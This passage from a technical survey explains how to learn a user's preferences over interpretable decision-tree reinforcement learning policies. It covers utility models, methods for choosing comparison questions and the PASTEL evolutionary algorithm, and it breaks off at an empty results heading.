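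A much smaller step size would stop the large swings in the weight on leaves, but it would barely change the weight on the yes-or-no feature. The curvature along the leaf-count direction can reach 0.25 × 500² = 62,500. Repeated gradient steps become unstable when the step size α exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, which here is 0.000032. At that step size, moving the yes-or-no weight by 0.5 would take more than 15,000 answers, even if every answer pushed it the same way with the largest possible error.

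Unpenalised maximum likelihood, when it has a solution, gives the same predictions whatever units the features are measured in, because the weights adjust to compensate. Adding a penalty on squared weights makes the predictions depend on the units, because the penalty barely affects a tiny weight, such as the weight per leaf, but can considerably shrink a larger one, such as the weight on a yes-or-no feature.

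Cosine similarity also depends on the features' units. Suppose that, with features scaled from 0 to 1, the true weights are −0.8 for leaf count and 0.2 for the yes-or-no feature, and the estimated weights are +0.8 and 0.2. The estimate reverses the user's main preference, and the similarity is −0.88. In raw units, the true and estimated weights on leaf count become −0.00078 and +0.00078, and the similarity rises to 0.99997.

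Zilberstein and colleagues orient every feature so that more is better and scale it from 0 to 1 for the calculation, but show participants the original units. This scaling works less well when a few extreme values set the range. If most of the available trees have fewer than 64 leaves, those trees all fall in the bottom 6% of a scale that reaches 1,024. Taking the logarithm of the leaf count would spread them out, but under the new model each doubling of the leaf count would reduce a tree's value to the user by the same amount, whereas in the original model each extra leaf does.

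### Why utility is usually linear

A linear utility over d features has only d unknown weights. Bıyık notes that Bayesian learning is difficult in practice for functions with many parameters, which pushes researchers towards simple forms.

Zilberstein and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of questions for linear utilities by counting. If each question has three possible answers (the first option, the second, or a tie), then Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different records. To reach accuracy ε with d features, a method must tell apart at least a constant times (1/ε)^(d−1) weight vectors, and each must produce a different record. So Q must grow at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε). Halving the error raises this limit by only a fixed number of questions per feature. The proof assumes error-free answers, and noise increases the number of questions needed.

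One could assume much less, namely that utility is monotone, meaning that more of a good feature never makes an option worse. Proposition 1 of the same paper shows that this alone is too little. It concerns two people with arbitrary monotone utilities and the task of finding the option with the highest total utility. For an even number of features d, any procedure that succeeds with probability at least 2/3 on every such pair of people needs an amount of communication that grows exponentially with d. The proof goes as follows:

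1. Take all options that have an equal positive amount of exactly half the features and none of the others. There are 6 of these for 4 features, 252 for 10 and 184,756 for 20.
2. Give each person a private list of some of these options. The person's utility is 1 for any option that has at least as much of every feature as an option on the list, and 0 otherwise. This utility is monotone.
3. Allow only options whose feature vectors have length 1. Raising one feature then means lowering another, so the only allowed options with utility 1 are those on the list itself.
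4. A total utility of 2 is possible only if the two lists share an option. Finding the best option therefore reveals whether the lists overlap. Earlier work in communication complexity shows that this takes an amount of communication proportional to the number of possible list entries.
5. An answer with three possibilities carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the number of questions must also grow exponentially.

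The proof needs two people because a single person could name a favourite. But the problem is similarly hard with a single person who can only answer comparisons. If exactly one of the 184,756 options has utility 1, every comparison that leaves it out is a tie, so finding it could take more than 90,000 questions.

The proposition describes a worst case built from all-or-nothing utilities, and real preferences are probably smoother. It also matters little when there are few features. With the four that Milani and colleagues use for CartPole, the construction has only six special options. For a problem of that size, the better arguments for linear utility are that it can be estimated from few answers and that a user can read the weights.

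Zilberstein and colleagues also fitted a linear utility to each participant in a study of heart-transplant policies, then asked each participant ten more questions. For the 13 participants who had explained their choices in writing, the linear model predicted 82.3% of the new answers. Language models given the earlier answers and the explanations predicted at most 79.2%, a difference of four answers out of 130. This suggests that a linear model can predict people's choices about as well as a language model, but the comparison did not include a fitted nonlinear utility, which might have done better.

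### Gaussian processes

Some compromises can never maximize a linear utility. Suppose three trees score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on reward and simplicity. If the two weights are positive and sum to 1, the third tree always has utility 0.45, and one of the other two has at least 0.5. No such weights can describe a user who prefers the balanced tree. Under a linear utility, going from 100 to 150 points of reward is also worth as much as going from 450 to 500. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, object to such constant trade-offs on the grounds that human preferences tend to be nonlinear.

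A Gaussian process avoids both restrictions because it has no weights. It is a probability distribution over utility functions in which the utilities of any set of trees are jointly normal. A formula called a kernel sets how strongly the utilities of two trees are correlated, usually according to how similar their features are, so an answer about trees B and C also changes the estimates for trees that resemble them. Fitting favors utilities that make the user's answers probable and penalizes utilities that differ sharply between similar trees.

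Bıyık compared a linear reward with a Gaussian process in a mini-golf study in which people ranked eight targets for a robot. A linear reward is always highest near the corners of the area the robot can reach, so the linear method repeatedly generated questions about shots near the edges. After 15 questions per person, the Gaussian process predicted choices significantly better, and users rated the robot's final performance higher. Because a linear reward handles targets inside the reachable area badly, the study shows how much a nonlinear model can gain when linearity fails, but not how often it fails.

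A Gaussian process is more flexible than a linear model, but the questions must cover more of the range of features. With a typical kernel, answers about small trees give almost no information about very large ones because the two are not similar, whereas a linear model applies the same weight per leaf to both. A Gaussian process also gives the user no short list of weights to dispute. Common kernels suit yes-or-no features poorly because they assume smooth changes, according to *DT-PBO* (2025), which proposes a readable alternative.

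### Tree-shaped utilities

In *DT-PBO*, the utility function is a decision tree that sorts the options into regions by their features and gives each region a value. To choose a split, the algorithm counts the winners on each side, using only the comparisons in which the split separates the winner from the loser. The split's score is the difference between the two counts, divided by the number of all comparisons at that node.

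Suppose a user has made ten comparisons of CartPole trees, and the candidate split is "depth below 4". In seven comparisons only the winner has depth below 4, in one only the loser does, and in two both trees are on the same side of the split. The split's score is (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6. If this is the best split available, the algorithm uses only the two same-side comparisons to look for further splits, which keeps the tree of splits small. It then estimates the regions' values from all comparisons between different regions, using a normal prior and a Laplace approximation.

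*DT-PBO* tests the method on eight mathematical functions that stand in for noise-free users, with 20 initial comparisons and 200 more. It measures regret, the true utility of the best option minus that of the recommended one. Compared with two Gaussian-process methods, the tree did somewhat worse on two smooth functions, about equally well on three, and better on three with more abrupt changes. It ran 10 to 400 times faster. On comparisons derived from people's rankings of sushi, the readable tree was nearly as accurate as a Gaussian process, predicting 88.8% of held-out answers against 89.5%.

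On another dataset, BELA, the tree matched 97% of the answers used to build it but only 63% of held-out ones, so a readable tree can also fit noise. The method also performs poorly on smooth functions of more than seven features. Its main drawback for choosing among policies is that it assigns the same value to every option in a region. If one region contains all trees with depth below 4 and reward above 480, the model predicts a 50% chance of either being preferred in any pair of them, even if one has 15 points more reward and is one level shallower.

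Tree-shaped models have also done well at scoring runs. Bewley and Lecue learned such models from synthetic and human feedback in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2022). Bewley and colleagues found them competitive with neural networks on synthetic preferences about flights.

Quadt and colleagues rate linear sums and decision trees as highly interpretable and Gaussian processes as poorly interpretable, but caution that even linear weights are not trivial to interpret. For example, a weight of −0.5 on depth applies to the whole range of 10 levels, so each extra level lowers the sum by 0.05. If the weight on reward is 0.5, losing 50 points of reward has the same effect.

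## Which policies should the user be asked to compare?

A good question rules out many of the weights a user might have. An answer does little to narrow the weights if anyone could have predicted it or if the user was only guessing. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that when pairs arrive at random, a learner can efficiently learn to predict further answers, but for many distributions of pairs it cannot recover the weights without strong assumptions, even if the user never errs. When the learner chooses the pairs, it can recover the weights efficiently too.

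### What to put side by side

*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) argues against asking users for ratings, because people find it unnatural to put a number on how much they like something, and the number may change with their mood. Comparisons are easier to make and usually more consistent over time.

In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) question what it would mean to compare single decisions, such as two steps in a route. Zilberstein and colleagues object to earlier organ allocation studies that asked people which of two patients should have priority. In their view, such questions confuse how a system should work with what it should achieve, so they show people the results of two whole allocation policies instead. In one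 example, option B gains 0.7 more life years per donor than option A and raises one-year survival on the waiting list from 53.5% to 67.4%, but the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients falls from 62.6% to 57.2%. Participants pick one or answer "too close to call".

Comparing single runs has a different problem, which is that the policy that is worse on average can often win. Suppose one CartPole policy scores 500 in half its runs and 100 in the other half, while another always scores 320. The steady policy has the higher average, 320 to 300, but a user who sees one run of each will see the erratic policy win half the time. Shao and colleagues argue for comparing policies by using this contrast between a policy whose runs are either good or bad and one that is always mediocre.

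The user then needs a readable description of each policy. A list of the action in every state is complete but tells most people very little. Shao and colleagues replace it with a few runs, weighted so that their average equals the policy's average on every objective. By Carathéodory's theorem, k + 1 runs are enough for k objectives. To find them without listing every possible run, the algorithm starts with one-step runs, extends them by a step, cuts the set back to k + 1, and repeats. A traveller might see that driving to the airport takes 40 minutes with probability 90% and three hours with probability 10%, while the subway always takes an hour.

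A random sample of runs would be simpler to show, but it could miss rare events. If a car crashes once in 1,000 trips, a sample of 100 trips has about a 90% chance of containing no crash. The weighted set avoids this problem for any event that counts as an objective, but it may not match the spread of the policy's scores. Two runs that score 290 and 310 have the same average as two that score 100 and 500, so a user who values consistency could be misled unless consistency is also an objective.

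If a user cares about a tree's structure as well as its performance, the comparison should show the tree itself and its average results, not just runs. It needs the average results because nobody can work them out by reading the tree.

### Pairs that force a trade-off

This example uses the three CartPole trees from the first section and only two features: reward divided by 500, and simplicity, defined as 1 minus a tenth of the tree's depth. We assume every user wants more of both, so neither weight is negative.

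| Tree | Reward | Depth | f = (reward, simplicity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 6 | (1.00, 0.4) |
| B | 450 | 2 | (0.90, 0.8) |
| C | 490 | 3 | (0.98, 0.7) |

If we add a tree D that scores 440 and has four levels, B beats it on both features. The user's choice between B and D therefore doesn't show how they trade score against depth, and at most shows whether they were paying attention.

The Pareto frontier is the set of options for which no other option is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. A, B and C are on the frontier, but D is not. Whatever a user's weights are, some tree on the frontier is at least as good for that user as any other, so a program can leave trees that are not on the frontier out of its questions and recommendations. This requires knowing whether users prefer more or less of each feature. If some users like deep trees, D may belong on the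 frontier.

### How one answer cuts the possible weights

Let w be the weight on reward and 1 − w the weight on simplicity, so every possible user is a point on a line from 0 to 1. C has higher utility than B when 0.98w + 0.7(1 − w) > 0.90w + 0.8(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 0.556. The other pairs give two more thresholds.

| Choice | What it implies if the user never errs |
|---|---|
| C over B | w > 0.556 |
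| A over B | w > 0.800 |
| A over C | w > 0.9375 |

A user who picks C over B and then B over A must have w between 0.556 and 0.8. Asking about A and C would add no information, because the first two answers already imply C over A.

If we instead plot the two weights as a point in the plane, each comparison corresponds to a line through the origin, perpendicular to the difference x between the two trees' features. The user's answer shows which side of the line their weights are on. With three features, the weights that sum to 1 form a triangle, and each answer cuts off part of it. Algorithms that learn weights this way are called cutting-plane methods.

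The three trees allow only three cuts, so no question about them could separate a user with w = 0.6 from one with w = 0.75. A program that can make up new pairs could put each cut in the middle of the remaining range. Seven error-free answers would then narrow w to a range less than 0.01 wide.

### When the weights no longer matter

Often a user doesn't need weights that precise. After the answers "C over B" and "B over A", C is the best of the three trees for every w that remains, even though the range is still 0.24 wide. Minimax regret, an approach that Boutilier and others developed for eliciting preferences, makes use of this. Zilberstein and colleagues define the maximum regret of an option as the most utility the user could lose by accepting it, over all weights consistent with the answers so far:

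MR(x) = max over w of [utility of the best available option − utility of x]

The program recommends the option whose maximum regret is smallest.

| Tree | Maximum regret before any answer | After the user picks C over B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.122 |
| B | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| C | 0.100 | **0.020** |

At the start, B and C are equally safe. After one answer, a user who gets C loses at most 0.02. The loss is largest for a user who cares only about reward and would prefer A. A natural next question is therefore whether the user prefers C or A, though a user who doesn't mind losing 0.02 can stop without answering it.

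A regret guarantee applies only to the options used to calculate it. If someone trains new trees next month, C's maximum regret could be much higher, but accurate weights would still be useful. Zilberstein and colleagues want utilities that they can reuse as organ-allocation policies change, so they aim to estimate the weights accurately. They also connect the two goals by showing that if the options include every profile of non-negative feature values with length 1, the maximum regret equals half the largest squared distance between the estimated and possible weight directions. An error of 0.05 in the weights then corresponds to a regret of 0.00125.

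### Cutting first and sieving afterwards

In both phases of Zilberstein and colleagues' algorithm, the questions are about hypothetical profiles of length 1. No such profile can beat another on every feature, so every question involves a trade-off.

The first phase makes cuts:

1. Keep the region of weights that agree with all the answers so far.
2. Find its analytic centre, which is the point that maximises the product of the distances to the region's walls. Before any answers, this is the point where all the weights are equal.
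3. Find the direction in which the region seems to extend furthest from the centre, judged by the curvature of the function that defines the centre.
4. Scale the centre to length 1, move a small distance along that direction both ways, and scale the two resulting points to length 1. These are the profiles in the question.
5. Cut the region according to the answer and go back to step 2.

The two profiles have equal utility under the current centre, so the cut always goes through that centre. With two features and a separation of 0.5 between profiles, the first question is (0.86, 0.51) against (0.51, 0.86). If the user picks the first profile, w must be above 0.5, and the new centre is at 0.79. The new centre is slightly above the midpoint of 0.75 because the original wall at w = 0 still counts towards the product.

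When the region is small enough, the weights are known to the desired accuracy. But nobody can predict how many cuts this will take, and if the desired accuracy is strict, further cuts can stop shrinking the region by a useful amount. So after a fixed number of questions (30 in the transplant study), the algorithm switches to sieving.

Sieving relies on a geometric fact. Among all profiles of length 1, the one that gives a user the highest utility points in the same direction as the user's weights. Finding the user's favourite profile therefore reveals the weights. The algorithm covers the possible directions with a dense set of candidate profiles, which runs to millions for six features and an error of 0.05. It then removes most of them without asking about them:

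1. Start with the candidate closest to the direction found in the first phase, and remove every candidate that could not beat it under any remaining weights.
2. Draw a small random sample of the remaining candidates, add the current favourite, and have the user sort them through pairwise comparisons. The winner becomes the new favourite.
3. Remove every candidate that the sorted order shows to be no better than the favourite.
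4. Repeat until few candidates remain, then find the best of those by direct comparison.

The CartPole trees show how step 3 works. Suppose the user ranks C above B and B above A, and a new tree E scores 495 with four levels, so f_E = (0.99, 0.6). E earns more reward than C but is deeper, so neither is better on both features. Yet

f_C − f_E ≈ 0.27(f_C − f_B) + 0.32(f_B − f_A)

The user's ranking implies that neither difference on the right lowers utility, so their weighted sum can't lower it either. C is therefore at least as good as E for this user, and the program has inferred this without asking the user to compare them.

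Cohen-Addad and colleagues introduced the sieve in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025). Their analysis depends on the conic dimension k, the length of the longest sequence in which no item's position relative to the first follows from the order of the items before it. If N candidates remain and each enters the sample with probability 2k/N, each round removes at least half of them on average. The proof goes through the candidates from best to worst and counts a candidate as a survivor if the sampled candidates before it do not rule it out. Each survivor that enters the sample lengthens such a sequence, so at most k survivors can enter. Since each survivor enters with probability 2k/N, the expected number of survivors is at most N/2.

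Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions for d features and an error of ε is at most of order

d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)) + T

where T is the number of questions in the first phase. Their lower bound for any method that always succeeds, which comes from the counting argument in the previous section, is of order d log(1/ε). With six features and ε = 0.05, ignoring T and the unknown constants, the two formulas give about 930 and 18. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than what might be possible, and the participants in the transplant study needed only about 40 questions on average. An algorithm by Ge and colleagues comes close to the lower bound, with order d log(d/ε), but was less robust to noise in simulations.

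Both of these bounds for the two-phase algorithm assume that users never make mistakes. One wrong answer in the first phase permanently removes the true weights from the region, unless the algorithm allows for error. It can do so by taking a choice of x over y to mean only that x is worse than y by at most a tolerance δ. In the sieve, small errors can add up. If each step in the user's ranking of C, B and A could be off by δ, C could be worse than E by as much as (0.27 + 0.32)δ. Other candidates need larger multipliers, which amplify the error. Zilberstein and colleagues show that capping the sum of the multipliers limits this error, but the sieve then removes fewer candidates, and the bound on the number of questions no longer follows automatically.

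### Choosing questions for a user who errs

A user who follows the Bradley–Terry model can make a mistake of any size, so no fixed δ is completely safe. The alternative is to keep a posterior distribution over the weights, so that a wrong answer makes the true weights less probable without ruling them out. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose questions for such a distribution by volume removal. With two options, this works as follows:

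1. Draw a sample of candidate weights from the posterior.
2. For each possible question, find the average probability p̄ that a user with one of these weights would pick the first option.
3. Ask the question with the largest value of 2p̄(1 − p̄).

The formula in step 3 gives the expected amount of probability that the answer removes, before the program rescales the posterior to sum to 1. It is largest when p̄ is one half. If users never err, this happens when half the candidates would pick each option.

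If users do err, p̄ can also be one half because every candidate user would be choosing at random. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues prove in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (2021) that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal. They suggest that the method has worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually stops at a local optimum instead.

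They replace it with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. For two options it equals

H(p̄) − average of H(p) over the candidates

where p is a single candidate's probability of picking the first option and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event in bits. The first term is large when the program can't predict the answer. The second is large when the user would also be unsure, and it counts against the question.

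The four equally likely candidates from the previous section, with β = 5, show how differently the two methods score questions.

| Question | Feature difference x | p̄ | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical trees | (0, 0, 0) | 50% | **0.500** | 0 bits |
| A modest trade-off | (0.4, −0.5, 0.1) | 54% | 0.497 | 0.11 bits |
| The same trade-off, twice as large | (0.8, −1.0, 0.2) | 56% | 0.493 | **0.30 bits** |

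Volume removal ranks the useless question first and the best one last. The two trade-offs would make the same cut if the user never erred, so an analysis that assumes no errors would rate them equally. For a noisy user, the larger trade-off is worth nearly three times as much as the smaller.

Both methods choose one question at a time, because finding the best sequence is computationally intractable in general. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) claimed that choosing the question with the highest information gain at each step is provably close to optimal. The 2021 article withdraws this guarantee, because information gain lacks a mathematical property that the proof needs when each question depends on earlier answers.

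### Informative questions and answerable ones

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. If the owner never made mistakes, the ideal question would be whether they prefer 24.9 or 25.1 mph, because the answer would halve the range. But those speeds are too close for a person to give a useful answer. Offering 22 or 28 mph would be better, because the midpoint is the same and most people could choose between them.

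They tested the difference on people. Fifteen participants compared simulated car manoeuvres and a robot's throws, and 12 compared the movements of a physical robot arm. In each experiment, participants answered 30 questions in random order, half from each method. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. The samples were small, and participants had first ranked the features to make their answers more consistent. The rival method was also already known to tend to ask about near-ties. Still, the results suggest that, for people, informative questions and easy questions conflict less than the noiseless analysis implies.

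Some conflict remains, because precise weights require close comparisons. Once the program has narrowed w to between 0.60 and 0.62, any question that could narrow the range further offers the user two options of nearly equal utility. One response is to accept "about equal" as an answer, which Bıyık and colleagues model with a minimum difference that the user can perceive. With this difference set to 1, a user facing two equally good options answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. Another response is to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and end the session when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.2 bits, the larger trade-off in the table would be worth asking about and the modest one would not. Someone still has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits justify taking a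 minute of the user's time.

Information gain measures difficulty only through the response model, in which a question is easy if the utilities are far apart. But two trees that differ widely on six features may be far apart in utility and still be hard to compare. To make questions easier to interpret, Bıyık and colleagues also try favouring pairs in which one feature differs much more than the others. Comparing trees that differ in only one feature would be useless if everyone agrees which direction of that feature is better, because the answer would be obvious. The simplest useful question therefore changes two features and keeps the rest equal, such as whether the user would give up 20 points of reward to make the tree one level shallower.

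Such a question is easy to write down, but there may be no tree that fits it. Zilberstein and colleagues can describe any profile they like because their participants judge only a table of results. A user who has to read the trees needs real ones, so the program can only choose among pairs of already trained trees, as PASTEL does with the trees it generates. The best available question may therefore be much less informative than the ideal one.

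## How can new policies be generated while preferences are still being learned?

A program that works with a fixed set of trees can only ask about and recommend trees in that set, which limits what it can learn about the user and how good its final recommendation can be. A film recommender has similar limits because it can't make new films. As Milani and colleagues point out, however, a program can make new policies while the user is still answering questions. Their algorithm PASTEL (Preference Aligned Selection of Trees via Evolutionary Learning) does so after every answer.

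### Asking and searching in turn

Alternating questions with search is older than PASTEL. Quadt and colleagues review about twenty algorithms, the earliest from 2003, that search for good solutions to problems with conflicting goals, pausing occasionally to ask a user about some of them. *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank* (2022) credits Phelps and Köksalan with pioneering the use of pairwise comparisons in such algorithms. Their algorithm turned a user's comparisons into a weighted sum to guide the search.

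Quadt and colleagues explain why it helps to ask users about their preferences during the search. Before the search, users know little about which trade-offs are possible, and the preferences they state may misdirect it. If users are asked only at the end, the search has to cover the whole Pareto frontier, and they have to pick from a long list. Users who answer questions during the search learn what is feasible and can adjust what they ask for. Simulations with fixed user weights cannot show this benefit, because the simulated user learns nothing from the options.

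In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), a reinforcement learning study, an expert compared each new demonstration by an agent with the best one so far. After each answer, the algorithm refitted a linear utility and used it to choose the next policy. A couple of dozen answers were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems, driving a car up a hill and treating cancer. The utility was computed from the shares of time that the agent spent in different kinds of situation. Akrour and colleagues chose these features of behaviour because a small change to a neural network's parameters can change what a robot does enormously, which makes preferences over the parameters very hard to learn.

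PASTEL similarly has the search change the tree while the preference model uses only the tree's features, but here some of those features describe the tree's structure. Milani and colleagues claim that PASTEL is the first algorithm to train interpretable reinforcement learning policies with preference feedback. That claim depends on the kind of policy, because the loop itself had precedents. An earlier method, ML-PIE, had already evolved readable formulas from user feedback.

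### The first trees

PASTEL gets its first trees from VIPER, the method with which Bastani and colleagues extracted the 769-node Pong tree. VIPER trains a tree to imitate a neural network that already performs well:

1. Let the network play, and record each state along with the network's action.
2. Fit a decision tree to these records with a standard algorithm.
3. Let the tree play, and record the states it reaches along with the action the network would have taken in each.
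4. Add these records to the old ones, fit a new tree, and go back to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the tree that does best in a final test.

Step 3 matters because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, and these lead to states that never came up in the network's own runs. An older method called DAGGER, which produced the 7,967-node Pong tree, also works this way. VIPER adds a weight for each state. Before fitting a tree, it resamples the records so that a state s appears in proportion to

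V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the network's total future reward from s and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first. The difference is the cost of the worst possible action. If the worst push costs 2 points when the pole is upright and 400 when the pole is about to fall, a record of the falling pole is 200 times as likely to enter the training data.

Bastani and colleagues use a small artificial problem to show why counting mistakes isn't enough. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy at every step but one and gets no reward, while a policy that always goes right disagrees at every step but one and gets nearly the maximum. They also prove a performance guarantee for a general version of the weighted method, but the proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees don't have.

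VIPER's trees are smaller than DAGGER's, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that they don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. Imitation alone doesn't penalize a tree for being large. When *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* distilled networks into trees with a limit of 1,024 leaves, the CartPole tree grew far larger than the task required.

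Milani and colleagues get a varied starting population by modifying VIPER. They run it with several limits on tree depth and keep the trees from every round instead of only the best one.

### One round of PASTEL

PASTEL also starts with three different guesses at the user's weights. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Remove every tree that is not on the Pareto frontier.
2. Choose a pair from the remaining trees and ask the user which is better.
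3. Update all three estimates of the weights with the logistic step described earlier, θ ← θ + α(o − p)x.
4. For each estimate, run an evolutionary search for trees that have high utility under it.
5. Pool the trees from the three searches and start the next round.

After the last question, each estimate votes for the tree it scores highest, and PASTEL recommends the winner, breaking ties at random.

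The filter in step 1 saves a lot of computing. Milani and colleagues note that with two features, the size of the frontier often grows only with the logarithm of the number of trees. With more features, it grows faster. Among 1,000 trees with independent, continuous features, the frontier would contain about 7 trees on average for two features and about 76 for four. Those 76 trees make 2,850 possible pairs, compared with 499,500 for all 1,000.

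To choose a pair in step 2, PASTEL calculates what each of the three estimates would become after each of the two possible answers. It measures the cosine similarity between the two updated versions of each estimate, averages it over the three estimates, and asks about the pair with the lowest average. One answer would add η(1 − p)x to the estimate and the other would subtract ηpx, where η is the step size, so the two updated versions differ by ηx whatever p is. Roughly speaking, the angle between them is widest when the trees differ a lot in their features but have about the same estimated utility.

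Here are the similarities for an estimate of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and η = 0.2:

| Question | Feature difference x | Similarity of the two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical trees | (0, 0, 0) | 1.000 |
| One tree better on everything | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.994 |
| A modest trade-off | (0.4, −0.5, 0.1) | 0.975 |
| The same trade-off, twice as large | (0.8, −1.0, 0.2) | **0.904** |

PASTEL would select the last question, which also scored highest on information gain in the previous section. It would never choose identical trees when a real trade-off was available, so it avoids the flaw in volume removal.

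Milani and colleagues took the idea of using several estimates from Query by Committee, a strategy of asking questions on which several models disagree. But PASTEL's score compares the two outcomes for one estimate at a time, so disagreement between the three estimates doesn't affect it. If the estimates converge, the starting guesses no longer matter much, but all three could still be wrong because they learn from the same answers.

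### Evolving a tree

PASTEL uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly replaces it with altered copies of its better members. PASTEL takes this approach because a decision tree has no gradient to follow. A node can switch from testing the pole's angle to testing the cart's position, but there is no intermediate test. Milani and colleagues note that if the policy were differentiable, one could use existing gradient-based methods for learning from preferences.

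To make one new generation, PASTEL does the following:

1. Score every tree by its estimated utility, f·θ̂, which serves as its fitness.
2. Pick a few trees at random and make the fittest of them a parent. Do this again for the other parent.
3. With a set probability, swap a randomly chosen subtree between the parents. This is crossover.
4. Make random changes, called mutations, to both of the resulting trees.
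5. Measure the features of both trees and add them to the new generation.
6. Go back to step 2 until the new generation is as large as the old one.

There are three kinds of mutation. A random mutation gives a node a new variable and cut-off, or a new action. Subtree rebuilding collects the training records that reach a node and uses imitation learning to grow a new subtree there. Subtree removal replaces everything below a node with a single action.

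Suppose the current estimate matches user 2 from the CartPole example, with weights (0.25, −0.5, −0.25) on reward, depth and whether the tree tests position. Tree A scores 500 points with six levels and tests position, so its fitness is −0.300. If removing a subtree leaves a tree that scores 480 with four levels and no longer tests position, the fitness rises to 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, which makes the smaller tree more likely to become a parent. If the estimate put weight 1 on reward and 0 on the other two, the same change would lower fitness from 1.00 to 0.96.

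According to *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (2025), selection keeps good trees in the population, while mutation encourages exploration, which helps prevent the search from converging too early on a local optimum. Evolved programs also tend to grow without getting better, a problem known as bloat. *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming* (2024) limits this growth through the fitness function. In PASTEL, a negative weight on depth or leaf count does so automatically. If the estimated weight on size is zero, fitness does not penalize bloat, which is correct only if the user really doesn't care about size.

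Other researchers had already evolved interpretable policies without asking users anything. *BASIL* (2025) describes a method by Custode and Iacca that evolves decision trees for reinforcement learning. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management* (2025) builds on this kind of method, evolving the tree's tests and using ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best action for each leaf. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) evolves equations instead of trees, also by swapping subtrees, and selects the best performers at each level of complexity for further mutation.

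Pruning is a simpler way to get trees of many sizes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* removes the nodes that the policy visits least, reruns the policy, and rejects any removal that lowers the reward too much. This cut one CartPole tree from eight leaves to six without hurting its performance. On the harder task of landing a simulated spacecraft, the average reward was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 136.8 with 121 and 206.4 with 32. Rewards varied widely between runs, but on these averages the 32-leaf tree is smaller and earns more reward than the 121-leaf tree, so only a method that keeps pruning after the reward drops would find it.

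Pruning can only produce trees already contained in the original. In PotholeWorld, one of PASTEL's two test problems, pruning the best overall tree can't produce the best shallow tree. Topin, Milani and colleagues designed the problem to have this property in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*.

### The test problems

In PotholeWorld, an agent drives 50 units along a three-lane road. It earns 0.9 points per unit in lane 1 and one point per unit in lanes 2 and 3, but lanes 2 and 3 contain potholes, and the agent loses 5 points for each one it hits. The agent sees only its position, so a tree assigns a lane to each stretch of road. A deep tree can dodge the potholes by switching between lanes 2 and 3. A very shallow tree does better by staying in lane 1, which earns about 45 of a possible 50 points. VIPER does poorly under a tight depth limit because it trains the tree to copy an expert that dodges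 potholes, which a shallow tree cannot do.

Milani and colleagues use a version with adjustable lane rewards. Its four features are reward (−170 to 49.95), depth (0 to 10), number of leaves (1 to 1,024) and whether the tree ever takes a particular action (0 or 1). Under the original rewards, always using lane 1 earns 5 points less than driving perfectly. That difference is only about 2% of the reward range, while one level of depth is 10% of the depth range. A user who weighted scaled reward and scaled depth equally would therefore give up those 5 points to remove a single level, and many users who dislike depth would be happiest with a one-leaf tree.

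Milani and colleagues ran each of the 35 simulated users from the first section three times per problem, with different random seeds. The users answered 20 questions about CartPole trees or 40 about PotholeWorld trees, with β = 10.

The experiments compare PASTEL with two baselines. VIPER picks the tree with the highest reward without asking the user anything. Randomized Dueling Preference Selection (RDPS) keeps a current favourite, asks the user to compare it with a randomly chosen challenger, and keeps the winner. RDPS doesn't estimate weights, so it can't use an answer about two trees to judge a third. One wrong answer can also make it discard the best tree it has found.

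### How to read the alignment score

Milani and colleagues measure success with a normalised alignment score:

score = (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

Here v is the recommended tree's utility under the user's true weights, θ. The value v_max comes from running the evolutionary search with θ, and v_min comes from running it with −θ. The score is 1 minus the regret, where regret is measured as a share of the difference in utility between the best and worst trees the search could find. A score near 1 means PASTEL did about as well as its own search does when given the user's true weights. If that search misses an excellent tree, the score won't reflect it.

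The worst tree can be so bad that ordinary trees score near the top of the scale. For user 1, with weights (0.75, −0.25, 0), the best of the three CartPole trees has utility 0.660, and a tree with ten levels that drops the pole after 10 points has utility −0.235. If these were the ends of the scale, tree A would score 0.93, although it was the worst of the three for this user. A difference of 0.10 on this scale is worth about 60 points of reward to user 1, so small differences near the top can matter.

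### Results

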